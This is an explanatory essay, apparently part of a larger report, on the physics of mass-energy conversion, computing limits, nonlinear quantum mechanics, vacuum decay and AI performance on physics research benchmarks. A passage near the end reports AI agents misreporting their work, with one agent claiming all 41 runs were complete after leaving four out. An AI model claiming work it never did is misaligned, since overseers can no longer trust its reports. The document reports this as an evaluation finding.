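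A proton and an antiproton can annihilate completely because their total baryon number is zero. But antimatter would be a way to store energy rather than a source of it, because it has no known natural supply and making an antiproton means making a proton as well. Making the pair takes at least as much energy as its annihilation releases.

The Standard Model itself allows baryon number to change. Gerard 't Hooft showed in 1976 that the fields of the weak force can rearrange in a way that changes it by three. A helium-3 nucleus, for example, could turn into a positron, an antimuon and an antineutrino. The fields have to get past an energy barrier of about 9 × 10^12 eV, and physicists call their arrangement at the top of the barrier a sphaleron. In ordinary matter the fields could only tunnel through the barrier, with a probability of roughly 10^-160, so such a change has probably never happened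 to any atom in the observable universe.

Above about 10^15 degrees, heat carries the fields over the barrier easily. The early universe was that hot, but recreating those conditions would be very hard. Matter at this temperature has so much energy that a ball of it more than about two centimetres wide would collapse into a black hole. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider collide with more energy than the barrier requires, but two colliding particles are very unlikely to produce a sphaleron, because it is such an orderly arrangement of fields. Physicists have looked for sphalerons there and found none.

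Proton decay would be another exception, but it is a conjecture beyond the Standard Model. In the decay Georgi and Glashow's theory favours, a proton becomes a positron and a neutral pion. The pion then turns into light and the positron annihilates with an electron, so all the mass becomes radiation. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰* (2020) puts the lifetime for this decay above 2.4 × 10^34 years, and above 1.6 × 10^34 years if an antimuon replaces the positron. The Super-Kamiokande team has since looked for decays that produce two pions, in *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰π⁰* (2026). If all the Earth's protons and neutrons decayed at the fastest rate the 2020 limit allows, they would produce less than one watt.

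Proton decay would need a catalyst to be a useful energy source, and magnetic monopoles might be one. In the early 1980s, Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan independently calculated that the monopoles predicted by some unified theories would make protons decay on contact. The monopole would survive and could be used again. But neutron stars would collect such monopoles and glow from the decays. Astronomers do not see this glow, so such monopoles must be very rare if they exist.

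Black holes could also convert matter completely into energy. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that they slowly evaporate by giving off radiation, which doesn't depend on whether the hole formed from protons or from something else. A black hole of a million tonnes would give off at least 3.6 × 10^14 watts, about 20 times as much power as humanity uses. Keeping its mass constant would require adding at least four grams of matter every second, pushed against the outgoing radiation into an object hundreds of times smaller than a proton. Known black holes are much heavier and colder, and they currently absorb more energy from the cosmic microwave background than they give off.

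The known laws of physics probably already allow matter to be converted completely into energy, but undiscovered physics might make it much easier. Sphalerons follow from the Standard Model, and Hawking radiation follows from applying quantum field theory near a black hole, where gravity is weak enough for physicists to trust the calculation. Nobody has observed either. Monopoles and the proton decay predicted by unified theories would require new laws.

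### Is energy always conserved?

The limit of mc² depends on energy conservation. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved if there is a symmetry in time, meaning that the laws of physics and the conditions in which they operate stay the same. An expanding universe changes over time, so general relativity does not give it a fixed total energy. Since the early universe, expansion has stretched the light of the microwave background by a factor of about 1,100. Each photon has lost energy by the same factor, and that energy has not gone anywhere else. If the density of dark energy is constant, its total energy grows as space expands.

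The expansion of the universe does not allow a perpetual-motion machine on Earth. Expansion has no noticeable effect inside a laboratory or even a galaxy, and energy conservation holds there as precisely as anyone can measure. In 1995 the astronomer Edward Harrison pointed out that a string tied to a distant galaxy could drive a generator as the expansion pulled the galaxy away. That would be an extra source of energy, but it would not increase the energy available from a kilogram of fuel.

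Getting more than mc² of energy from a mass m locally would require the laws of physics to change over time. Atomic clock comparisons show that the strength of electromagnetism changes by no more than a few parts in 10^18 a year. The mc² limit is therefore about as secure as the speed-of-light limit.

### Which laws limit computers?

The main limits on computing come from different parts of physics.

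| What is limited | Limit | Law that supports it | Does it depend on quantum gravity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5.4 × 10^50 steps a second for one kilogram | Quantum mechanics | No |
| Heat | At least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules for each bit erased at room temperature | Second law of thermodynamics | No |
| Memory, for a given energy and size | 2.6 × 10^42 bits for one kilogram in a ball 20 centimetres wide | Quantum field theory | No |
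| Memory, for a given surface area | 1.4 × 10^69 bits per square metre | Holographic bound | Yes |

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out how the speed of light, Planck's constant and the strength of gravity limit a computer's speed and memory, and warned that nobody may ever reach these limits. Jacob Bekenstein first derived the limit on memory for a given energy and size from a thought experiment about lowering an object into a black hole, but physicists have since proved a version of it without using gravity. The holographic bound, by contrast, has a lot of theoretical support but concerns black holes and the Planck length, where nobody has tested any theory.

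Quantum gravity also matters for proposals to exceed the limits. One imagined computer takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds and could solve the halting problem. Aaronson points out in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that the time per step would fall to the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, in fewer than 150 steps. Most physicists think shorter times have no meaning, but the physics at that scale is untested.

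Even the fastest possible computer would be too slow for some problems. A one-kilogram computer running at the speed limit since the Big Bang would have taken about 2 × 10^68 steps, too few to try every combination of 230 yes-or-no choices. Designing a material or a schedule can easily involve more choices, so a way to avoid trying every combination could help far more than a faster computer.

### What a small change to quantum mechanics could do

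Many such searches belong to a class called NP, which contains problems whose proposed answers are easy to check. The hardest of them are NP-complete: an efficient method for one would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. One example is deciding whether a route through a network can visit each point exactly once and return to the start. A method is efficient if the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³, rather than exponentially, such as 2^n. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-complete problems.

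Quantum computers probably don't change this. A quantum computer can put all 2^n candidate answers into one combined state, but measuring the state gives only one of them, usually a wrong one. Lov Grover found the best general method in 1996. It needs about 2^(n/2) steps, which reduces 10^30 steps to 10^15, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with n. Charles Bennett and colleagues had proved that no quantum method can do better unless it uses special structure in the problem.

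Their proof relies on quantum mechanics being linear. In 1998 Abrams and Lloyd, in *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems*, showed what could happen if it isn't:

1. Put n qubits, the quantum version of bits, into an equal combination of all 2^n candidate answers.
2. Run the check once on the whole combination and store the result in an extra qubit.
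3. Reverse the first step and measure the n qubits. At least a quarter of the time they all read zero. The extra qubit is then almost entirely in the state "no", with a "yes" part of size about s/2^n, where s is the number of correct answers.
4. Apply a nonlinear operation to the extra qubit repeatedly, until a measurement can tell whether s is zero.

With 100 qubits and one correct answer, the "yes" part has a size of about 8 × 10^-31. The possible states of a qubit correspond to points on a sphere. Ordinary quantum operations rotate the sphere, so two points that start close together stay close. A nonlinear operation stretches parts of the sphere. If each use doubles the distance between the two points, 100 uses are enough to separate them.

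The method could work even if the nonlinearity were very weak. If each use stretched the distance by only one part in 10^12, separating the points would take about 7 × 10^13 uses, still far fewer than 10^30. Tighter experimental limits on nonlinearity would therefore mean the method must be slower, but experiments can't rule it out unless they show that quantum mechanics is exactly linear.

Errors are a more serious problem, because the stretching magnifies them too. Abrams and Lloyd gave a second method that they thought was robust against small errors. It pairs up the candidates and marks both members of a pair if either is correct. The number of marked candidates doubles each round, so after n rounds all of them are marked. Aaronson doubted that this method was robust, because the operation that marks the pairs might also magnify errors, and the usual methods of quantum error correction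 don't work in a nonlinear theory. So it is unclear whether a real nonlinear computer could solve NP-complete problems. Abrams and Lloyd thought that quantum mechanics is probably exactly linear, and took their result as further evidence for this.

### Signals to Bob and to other branches

Gisin and Polchinski found that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics tend to allow instant signalling, which is a separate reason to doubt them. This problem applies directly to Abrams and Lloyd's second method, which uses an operation that turns 0 and 1 into the same state. *Quantum interpretations, causality and quantum computation* (2024) shows that Alice could signal to Bob just by choosing whether to apply an operation of this kind to her half of an entangled pair.

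Gisin's theorem has exceptions. Bielińska, Eckstein and Horodecki (2024), in *Superluminal signalling and chaos in nonlinear quantum dynamics*, point out that it assumes Alice can make any measurement and that the nonlinear change acts on Bob's particle alone. They found that Alice could still generally signal when the change acts on both particles together, in three different ways. In one case she couldn't, but only if the laws of physics allow only one kind of measurement. *Causality Violation and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2014) describes another exception, a model Adrian Kent built to avoid Gisin's argument.

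Polchinski found a more general way to prevent faster-than-light signals in Weinberg's theory. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, a measurement with two possible outcomes splits the world into two branches, one for each outcome. Polchinski showed that if Weinberg's theory is altered to prevent faster-than-light signals, people in one branch can usually send messages to the other. He called this an "Everett phone", after Hugh Everett, who proposed the many-worlds view. *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches* (2026) quotes his comment that this seems "even more bizarre than faster-than-light communication", though he did not think it was clearly inconsistent.

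*A Causal Framework for Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics* (Kaplan and Rajendran, 2021) develops a theory of this type, in which a charged particle responds to the usual electric and magnetic fields plus a small number, ε, times the average of those fields over all branches. The influence travels no faster than light. People could use a quantum random number to assign each branch a different part of a computation, and the branch that found the answer could then send it to the others. Kaplan and Rajendran say any other kind of work could be divided the same way. But each branch contributes less to the average when there are more of them, so the signal would get weaker as the search got larger.

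### Have experiments found any nonlinearity?

*An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to detect an Everett phone at Fermilab. The team measured qubits on a quantum processor to get random bits. For each 1, a computer turned on a powerful radio source. For each 0, it left the source off and listened with a sensitive amplifier at about 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. If branches can affect each other, a small fraction of the source's power, ε²/4, should leak from the branch where the source is on into the branch where the amplifier is listening.

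The team mixed in ordinary computer-generated bits for comparison, because these don't split the world into branches with different values. They also avoided learning the bits' values, in case their own behaviour then differed between branches and weakened the effect. They found no extra power, which limits ε to about 1.15 × 10^-12 with 90% confidence. This is the strictest laboratory limit on this kind of nonlinearity, about 40 times tighter than the first test of the same design. An earlier experiment, *Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry* (2022), reached 5.4 × 10^-12 with a single trapped ion. SQMS Center's *A test of the linearity of quantum mechanics* notes that a positive result would have led to vastly more powerful computers.

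Kaplan and Rajendran pointed out a loophole in these limits. If our universe grew out of quantum fluctuations, as the theory of inflation suggests, our branch may be a tiny part of the whole quantum state. The average over all branches would then include almost nothing of what happens in our laboratories, so experiments like Fermilab's would find nothing even if ε were large, and the Everett phone would be useless for computing.

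Other nonlinear theories need different tests. One adds a term that depends on the logarithm of the wave function, and experiments with neutrons limit its strength to 3.3 × 10^-15 eV. Zeng, Bassi and colleagues (2026), in *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics*, propose a test sensitive to 1.2 × 10^-16 eV, using caesium atoms held in narrow tubes of light. Ordinary quantum mechanics predicts that the cloud of atoms in each tube will expand and contract at exactly twice the frequency of the trap, and the extra term would change this ratio. Nicolas and Schwarz (2026), in *Where should we look for the deviation from quantum mechanics?*, suggest studying a state of helium that lasts about two hours, because even a weak nonlinearity could noticeably change how it decays. Its measured lifetime agrees with theory, but the measurement has an uncertainty of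 6.5%.

Theories like Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber's, which add random events to quantum mechanics, would not help with computing in this way. The randomness makes the statistics linear again, which prevents signalling but also removes the stretching that Abrams and Lloyd's method needs. Experiments are starting to rule out such theories. *Challenging spontaneous quantum collapse* (2026) used the XENONnT dark-matter detector to exclude, for the first time, parameter values in the range originally proposed for the best-known of these theories.

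### Computing with a time loop

Faster-than-light travel and shortcut wormholes would probably allow loops in time, and a computer that used such a loop would be extremely powerful. In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that whatever enters a loop must have the same probabilities as what comes out. This resolves the paradox of someone who goes back in time and kills their grandfather. The person is born with probability 1/2, and so travels back and prevents the birth with probability 1/2, which leaves the probability of birth at 1/2.

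A computer could use the same rule to search. Suppose the candidate answers are the numbers 0 to 7 and only 5 is correct. The computer takes a number from the loop and checks it. If the number is correct, the computer sends it back unchanged. Otherwise, it adds one, or changes 7 to 0, and sends back the result. If 3 came out of the loop, 4 would go in, which is inconsistent. Spreading the probability over several numbers would also be inconsistent, because any probability on a wrong number would move to the next number until it reached 5. So the loop has to produce 5 from the start. The same method would work for 2^100 candidates, and the computer would still only have to check one.

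Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, found that a computer with such a loop could efficiently solve every problem in a class called PSPACE, and no others. An ordinary computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, but may take a very long time. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much harder problems, such as deciding whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n × n Go board.

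To solve such a problem, the computer takes from the loop one stage of a long calculation and a guess at the final answer. It carries out the next step and sends the result back with the same guess. If the calculation has finished, it instead sends back the first stage with the actual answer. The only consistent possibility is that every stage is equally likely and comes with the correct answer, so reading any one of them solves the problem. A quantum computer with a loop could do no more than an ordinary computer with a loop.

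All this depends on Deutsch's rule, which nobody can test without a time loop. In 2011 Lloyd and colleagues proposed a different rule under which loops would be less powerful but could still solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

### Is the hardness of problems a law of physics?

Aaronson suggests reversing this reasoning. If nobody can solve NP-complete problems efficiently in the physical world, then quantum mechanics must be exactly linear, time loops can't exist, and nothing can store a number with unlimited precision. He thinks this assumption could eventually become a principle like the second law of thermodynamics, which physicists use to judge new theories. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) treats a candidate theory as implausible if it would let people solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

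The main evidence is that several promising ideas for solving these problems fail for quite different reasons. Someone could leave a computer running on Earth, travel at nearly the speed of light and return to find the answer, but gaining an exponential amount of time would take an exponential amount of energy. Soap films between pegs are supposed to form the shortest network that connects the pegs, which is very hard to find in general. When Aaronson tried this with glass plates and copper rods, the films usually settled into the shortest network for three or four pegs, but often failed to with more.

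One objection is that people could have made a similar argument about factoring large numbers, which seemed intractable until Peter Shor found an efficient quantum method in 1994. A physicist who treated the difficulty of factoring as a law would have wrongly rejected ordinary quantum mechanics. Aaronson replies that NP-complete problems are much more general than factoring. An efficient method for solving them would find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, and could find the simplest pattern behind almost any set of data.

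That makes such a method more surprising but not impossible. Nuclear fuel would once have seemed too good to be true as well. The principle also depends partly on mathematics, since an efficient method for ordinary computers would refute it without any new physics. The principle gives good reason to doubt nonlinear quantum mechanics and time loops, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the speed-of-light limit or the conservation of energy, which comes from direct measurements.

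## Could undiscovered physics make a secure future impossible?

New physics could let a civilization do more damage as well as more useful work. Nuclear physics, for example, led to both power stations and bombs. A later discovery might allow a disaster that no civilization could survive, however far it had spread. The best-studied candidate is vacuum decay, in which empty space changes to a state of lower energy and the change spreads. Current measurements suggest that this can happen, though probably not by itself for an extremely long time. Nobody knows whether a civilization could cause it.

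### Low risk that stays low

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines existential security as a state in which the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential is low and stays low. *What is existential security* explains that the yearly risk must either keep falling or settle at an extremely low level, though it need not be zero. If the risk is p every year, the chance of surviving N years is about e^(−pN). A yearly risk of one in a million gives a 37% chance of lasting a million years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten million. If the risk is 10% in the first century and halves each century after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%.

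Better institutions and technology can reduce many risks, but the laws of physics may keep the total risk too high for a secure future. If empty space decays spontaneously at some rate, nobody can reduce the yearly risk below that rate without changing the vacuum. If the laws let a small group destroy everyone, security requires that no group ever does so.

### Why the vacuum may not be stable

The Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, has a strength of 246 GeV throughout empty space. Its energy is lower there than at any nearby strength, so it stays put, like a ball in a valley. But its energy may be lower still at a much greater strength. If so, the field could reach that strength by quantum tunnelling.

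At a large strength h, the field's energy density is roughly

V(h) ≈ ¼λh⁴

where λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. If λ were always positive, the energy would keep rising and there would be no deeper valley. The measured Higgs mass puts λ at about 0.13 at low energies, but its value changes with energy. Steingasser (2024), in *Higgs criticality in and beyond the Standard Model*, explains that the top quark, the heaviest known particle, pulls λ down. The strong force weakens this pull at higher energies, so λ eventually levels off and turns back up. With the measured masses, it has already become negative by then. It crosses zero at 10^10 to 10^11 GeV and is lowest at about 10^17 GeV.

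Steudtner (2024), in *Stability of the Higgs Potential in the Standard Model and Beyond*, calculated how much each measured value would have to change, on its own, to keep λ positive.

| Quantity | Measured value | Value needed for stability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs mass (GeV) | 125.20 ± 0.11 | Above 127.85 | 24σ |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | Above 0.1213 | 3.7σ |
| Top mass from production rates (GeV) | 172.4 ± 0.7 | Below 171.10 | 1.9σ |
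| Top mass from comparison with simulations (GeV) | 172.57 ± 0.29 | Below 171.10 | 5.1σ |

The last row seems to rule out stability, but physicists do not know exactly how the top mass in the simulations relates to the top mass in the theory, and the difference could be about 0.5 GeV. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) puts the threshold at 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV and also finds that the conclusion about stability depends on which top mass one uses. A future electron-positron collider could measure the top mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV, which would remove most of this uncertainty.

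### How long would it last?

If λ does become negative, the rate of decay in a given volume depends mainly on the factor

e^(−8π²/3|λ|)

where λ has its lowest value. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, found a lowest value of −0.0138, which makes this factor about 10^-826. Doubling λ to −0.0276 would make it about 10^-414. Small errors in the measured masses therefore change the lifetime by hundreds of powers of ten.

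Andreassen and colleagues estimated a lifetime of 10^161 years, with a 95% range from 10^65 to 10^1383. Khoury and Steingasser (2021), in *Gauge hierarchy from electroweak vacuum metastability*, got 10^983 years, with a 68% range from 10^553 to 10^2393. They used a lower top quark mass and defined the lifetime differently. Andreassen and colleagues calculated when a bubble of the new vacuum becomes likely in a region whose width in light-years roughly equals the number of years elapsed. Khoury and Steingasser counted only bubbles that could reach a given observer, and the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how many can. Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, calculated a decay rate that gives a lifetime of about 10^227 years by the first definition and 10^877 by the second.

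Even a vacuum lifetime of 10^65 years is far longer than stars will shine. *Cosmological Aspects of Higgs Vacuum Metastability* (Markkanen, Rajantie and Stopyra, 2018) points out that a vacuum that can decay eventually will. But if the Standard Model holds at all the relevant energies, a civilization could safely ignore natural decay for any period it might plan for.

### New particles could change the verdict

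Nobody has tested the Standard Model anywhere near 10^10 GeV, and new particles could make the vacuum more or less stable. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) examines the simplest addition, one new particle without spin. Steudtner shows that such a particle's interaction with the Higgs always pushes λ up, so a strong enough interaction would make the vacuum stable. Heavy partners of the neutrinos can push λ down, and Khoury and Steingasser found that these partners could shorten the vacuum's lifetime to about 10^130 years. *Saving or Destroying the Universe with Axion-Like Particles* (2025) uses the vacuum's survival to limit how strongly one kind of hypothetical particle can interact with known ones.

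Vacuum decay is an exception to the rule that undiscovered high-energy physics hardly matters at low energies. Andreassen and colleagues note that new physics at any energy could open another path for the field to tunnel through. They conclude that nobody can give a minimum lifetime for the vacuum that allows for unknown physics. So even if the known laws cover everyday life, as Carroll argues, they don't guarantee that it will continue.

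### Could a civilization escape by spreading out?

Settling other stars protects against most disasters, because whatever destroys one planet leaves the others intact, but it gives little protection against vacuum decay. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (2015) points out that nobody could see a bubble before it arrived, because it travels at almost the speed of light. The bubble would overtake a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light with a one-light-year lead within about a century.

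If dark energy is constant, though, neither a bubble nor a spacecraft that started here today could ever cross the cosmic event horizon. Groups of travellers who set out in different directions will eventually be beyond each other's horizons, so no single bubble could destroy them all. *Riding Gravity Away from Doomsday* (2015) suggests keeping at least one civilization in each horizon-sized region. Adding more civilizations to the same region helps less, because one bubble would probably destroy them all.

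Separation gives civilizations more time but does not make any of them permanently safe. If n isolated civilizations each survive for an average time T, the last one survives for an average of T(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). With two civilizations, that is 1.5 times as long as one would survive alone, and with a thousand it is only about 7.5 times as long. The protection also depends on dark energy. If dark energy fades and the horizon disappears, a bubble could eventually reach any galaxy.

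### Cosmic rays as a safety test

Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, asked whether a particle accelerator could start vacuum decay. They looked for natural collisions at higher energies than accelerators reach. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth's atmosphere with energies of up to about 10^20 eV. But when a fast proton hits a stationary one, most of the energy goes into the forward motion of the debris. That leaves only about 4 × 10^14 eV for the collision itself, roughly 30 times as much as in the Large Hadron Collider.

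Two cosmic rays that collide head-on waste none of their energy in this way. Such collisions are extremely rare in any one place, but Hut reports in *Vacuum Stability* that plenty have happened within the region that could have affected us by now, with energies of up to 10^20 eV, about seven million times the Large Hadron Collider's. Since we are still here, colliders like today's should be safe. An accelerator at the Planck energy would exceed the energy of these collisions by a factor of 10^8, so the argument would not cover it.

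Hut extended the argument in 1984 to collisions between heavy nuclei and suggested that finding out which nuclei cosmic rays contain would strengthen it. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) adds a theoretical reason for confidence that does not depend on our having survived. It finds that, in the Standard Model, the chance of a particle collision starting vacuum decay is exponentially small.

### Nobody observes a destroyed universe

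The argument from survival is flawed because observers exist only where no such disaster has happened. Even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region every 10,000 years, everyone still alive would find that their own region had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to correct this flaw in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*

The correction is easy for some other disasters. If cosmic rays could turn planets into black holes, for example, astronomers could check whether other planets and old stars had survived. That check does not work for vacuum decay, because we would see another planet destroyed only at the moment of our own destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. With an average of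 one decay per billion years, only 5% of regions would survive an extra three billion years. A planet that formed three billion years before the Earth would be about 20 times as likely to have observers at the same age.

Tegmark and Bostrom compared such predictions with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that these disasters strike a given place less than about once per billion years. A report for Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that nature produces dangerous collisions, if there are any, at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Together, these figures limit the risk from accelerators to at most 10^-12 a year.

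Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's date of formation gives no information about disasters that can only strike a planet once it exists. This objection holds for asteroids and supernovae, but vacuum decay would also stop later planets from forming, so the method still works for vacuum decay, where it is most needed. Kent's objection to the accelerator limit is harder to answer. On the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, nature produces the collisions only ten times as often as accelerators do, which would raise the limit to 10^-10. Kent also argued that even 10^-12 was not clearly reassuring, because the disaster would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations.

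Reasoning about observers can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In an expanding universe that lasted for ever, random fluctuations would occasionally produce brief observers with disordered experiences, and these would eventually outnumber ordinary observers. Page argues in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* that our orderly experiences make it unlikely that disordered observers predominate, so the universe probably decays before they can. But Page's way of counting observers might equally be wrong, and physicists have no agreed way to count them. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit is more trustworthy because it needs only a comparison between planets of different ages. It is still weak for long-term purposes, since it allows a 63% chance of destruction in the next billion years.

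### Things that nature never makes

Cosmic rays test only the kinds of event that nature produces. A technologically mature civilization might arrange matter and energy in ways that have never occurred naturally, and then neither Hut and Rees's argument nor Tegmark and Bostrom's limit would apply. Laboratories already make things colder than anything known in nature, as the physicist Adam Brown mentions in *Adam Brown*, an interview with Patel. Brown thinks that deliberately changing the vacuum would be far beyond present technology, mainly because it would need extremely precise control, but he sees nothing in the known laws of physics that forbids it.

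Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists how likely it is that our vacuum can decay. The 20 who replied gave an average probability of 45.6%. Seven gave at least 70%, mostly because the Standard Model predicts that it can, and seven gave 10% or less, mostly because they expect the model to fail at the high energies involved. The other six answered 50%, often to indicate that nobody can know.

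The physicists also estimated the probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay, assuming that decay is possible. The average was 18.8%, but hardly anyone gave an answer near it. Eleven said 0%, and four of them argued that if anything could trigger decay, the hot early universe or some later natural event would already have done so. This argument has the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom identified, and it also assumes that technology could do nothing that hasn't already happened naturally. Five said at least 90%, arguing that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics permit. But a process can be physically possible without anyone being able to make it happen reliably. With so few replies and such extreme answers, the survey is better evidence of disagreement than of any particular probability.

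### What writers on long-term risk conclude

*Destroying the universe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that our vacuum can decay at about 90% and the chance that a civilization could deliberately trigger it at about 25%. It concludes that letting everyone settle space without common control would be unwise. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that spreading to other stars makes a civilization less secure, because it creates more independent groups that could start such a disaster. If 100,000 groups each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting one, the first would occur after about 10,000 years on average.

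Brown told Patel that if people could destroy everything within reach of light, some form of government would have to stop them. A technology might be so useful that each owner would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing such a disaster, but with a trillion owners, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. Brown also speculated that distant descendants might try to change the vacuum on purpose, to weaken dark energy and reach more resources. An error could leave them in a vacuum where life is impossible.

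A reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that a civilization spread across the galaxy would be almost invulnerable unless we are very wrong about physics. Another reply adds that fast probes and cosmic expansion would save some settlements even if most were lost. The first reply is too confident about vacuum decay, because the Standard Model predicts that the vacuum can decay. But it is right that the danger depends mainly on unsettled physics. If no technology can trigger decay, having more independent groups does not increase this risk.

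A final theory could settle the matter. Half of the physicists in Stone and colleagues' survey said that research on theories beyond the Standard Model would help them decide whether the vacuum can decay. If a final theory showed that our vacuum has the lowest possible energy, no machine could make it decay. If it showed that a lower state exists, physicists would still have to work out whether any arrangement of matter could trigger the change. If string theory's landscape is real, a lower state is likely, but nobody can yet use the theory to calculate how fast our vacuum would decay. The research that could rule out the danger might also reveal how to trigger the decay, so a civilization could not know in advance whether finding the answer would make it safer.

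## Could a superintelligent science find the final theory and know it?

Freeman Dyson's objection that Weinberg overrated the human mind is weaker if machines can search for the final theory. In 2026 AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a much more capable system might well find a physical theory that fits every observation. Knowing whether that theory was final would be harder, because some of the decisive experiments may be beyond any civilization's abilities, and no experiment can show that there is no deeper theory.

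Theoretical physicists work out what known theories imply, propose new theories and look for ways to test them. By late 2026, AI systems matched leading specialists at the first task but were far less reliable at open-ended research. Testing theories depends on experimental equipment and on nature as well as on intelligence.

### Calculations with one right answer

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. Each problem extends a known result by known methods, and its answer is easy to check but hard to guess. A leading expert would typically need a day or less to solve one. One problem is to find when the radiation from a certain kind of black hole begins to carry information out. A published paper had answered a similar question in five dimensions of space and time, and the problem is set in four.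 The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care at points where they become infinite. This took one of the physicists who wrote the original paper about a day.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of less than $3 each. Without the web it solved 46, which suggests that it had memorized much of the literature. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without the web. Each agent tried the set only once under each condition, so small differences mean little.

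All five agents tested failed the same problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Physicists do something similar when they infer a law from data. But solving this problem also required reading its terms in an unusual way, so the agents' failure is weak evidence that AI is bad at finding laws.

### Whole research projects

In *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. The original projects took about 270 days on average. An AI agent receives roughly what a supervisor would tell a student at the start, then has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. A program checks the numbers, and another AI system grades the work against the physicists' requirements. A run fails if it misses even one essential requirement.

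Each of 26 combinations of model and settings tried every task three times, for 168 runs per combination. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 runs. In another 31, it got the numbers right but missed an essential requirement. GPT-6 Astra passed 39.

Physicists also read a full set of 168 GPT-6 Astra runs to find out what had gone wrong. They blamed a lack of rigour for 48% of the failures and poor physical intuition for 34%, and rarely found gaps in the model's knowledge of physics. Typically, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the original work, so the check could not reveal the mistake. They also found nine runs that the graders had wrongly failed.

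The problems in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had no known solutions. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The agents saw these conditions in advance and had no time limit. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 papers the description did not match the agent's code, and in 68 papers the agent claimed work it had never done. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, checked its progress against the schedule instead of the plan, and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

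| Test | What the AI had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | 50 calculations with checkable answers | 49 correct |
| You and colleagues | 56 projects that physicists had already done, three attempts at each | 46 of 168 runs passed |
| Lee and colleagues | 15 unsolved problems | No paper met every condition |

Strict marking explains part of the gap. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions specific to each problem in Lee and colleagues' test, but a single miss failed a paper. Errors are also more likely in long projects. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 50 steps right in a row.

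The main reason is probably that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research. Chandra and colleagues point out that someone must first construct a theory, find a good question to ask of it and turn that question into a calculation. They report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents have poor taste in problems and are bad at switching to a simpler question when the first proves too hard.

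These scores are rising quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, passed only 12 of its 168 runs in You and colleagues' test. The results are therefore a poor guide to what AI will be able to do in ten years. They also provide little evidence about whether AI can develop fundamental theory, because none of the three tests required a new theory. The best evidence on that question comes from a single paper.

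### A proposed quantum theory of gravity

In late November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, which proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. Chandrasekaran credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop several of the calculations and proofs over many months, in exchanges totaling about 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that the model reads and writes). *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chandrasekaran also works on OpenAI's reasoning team.

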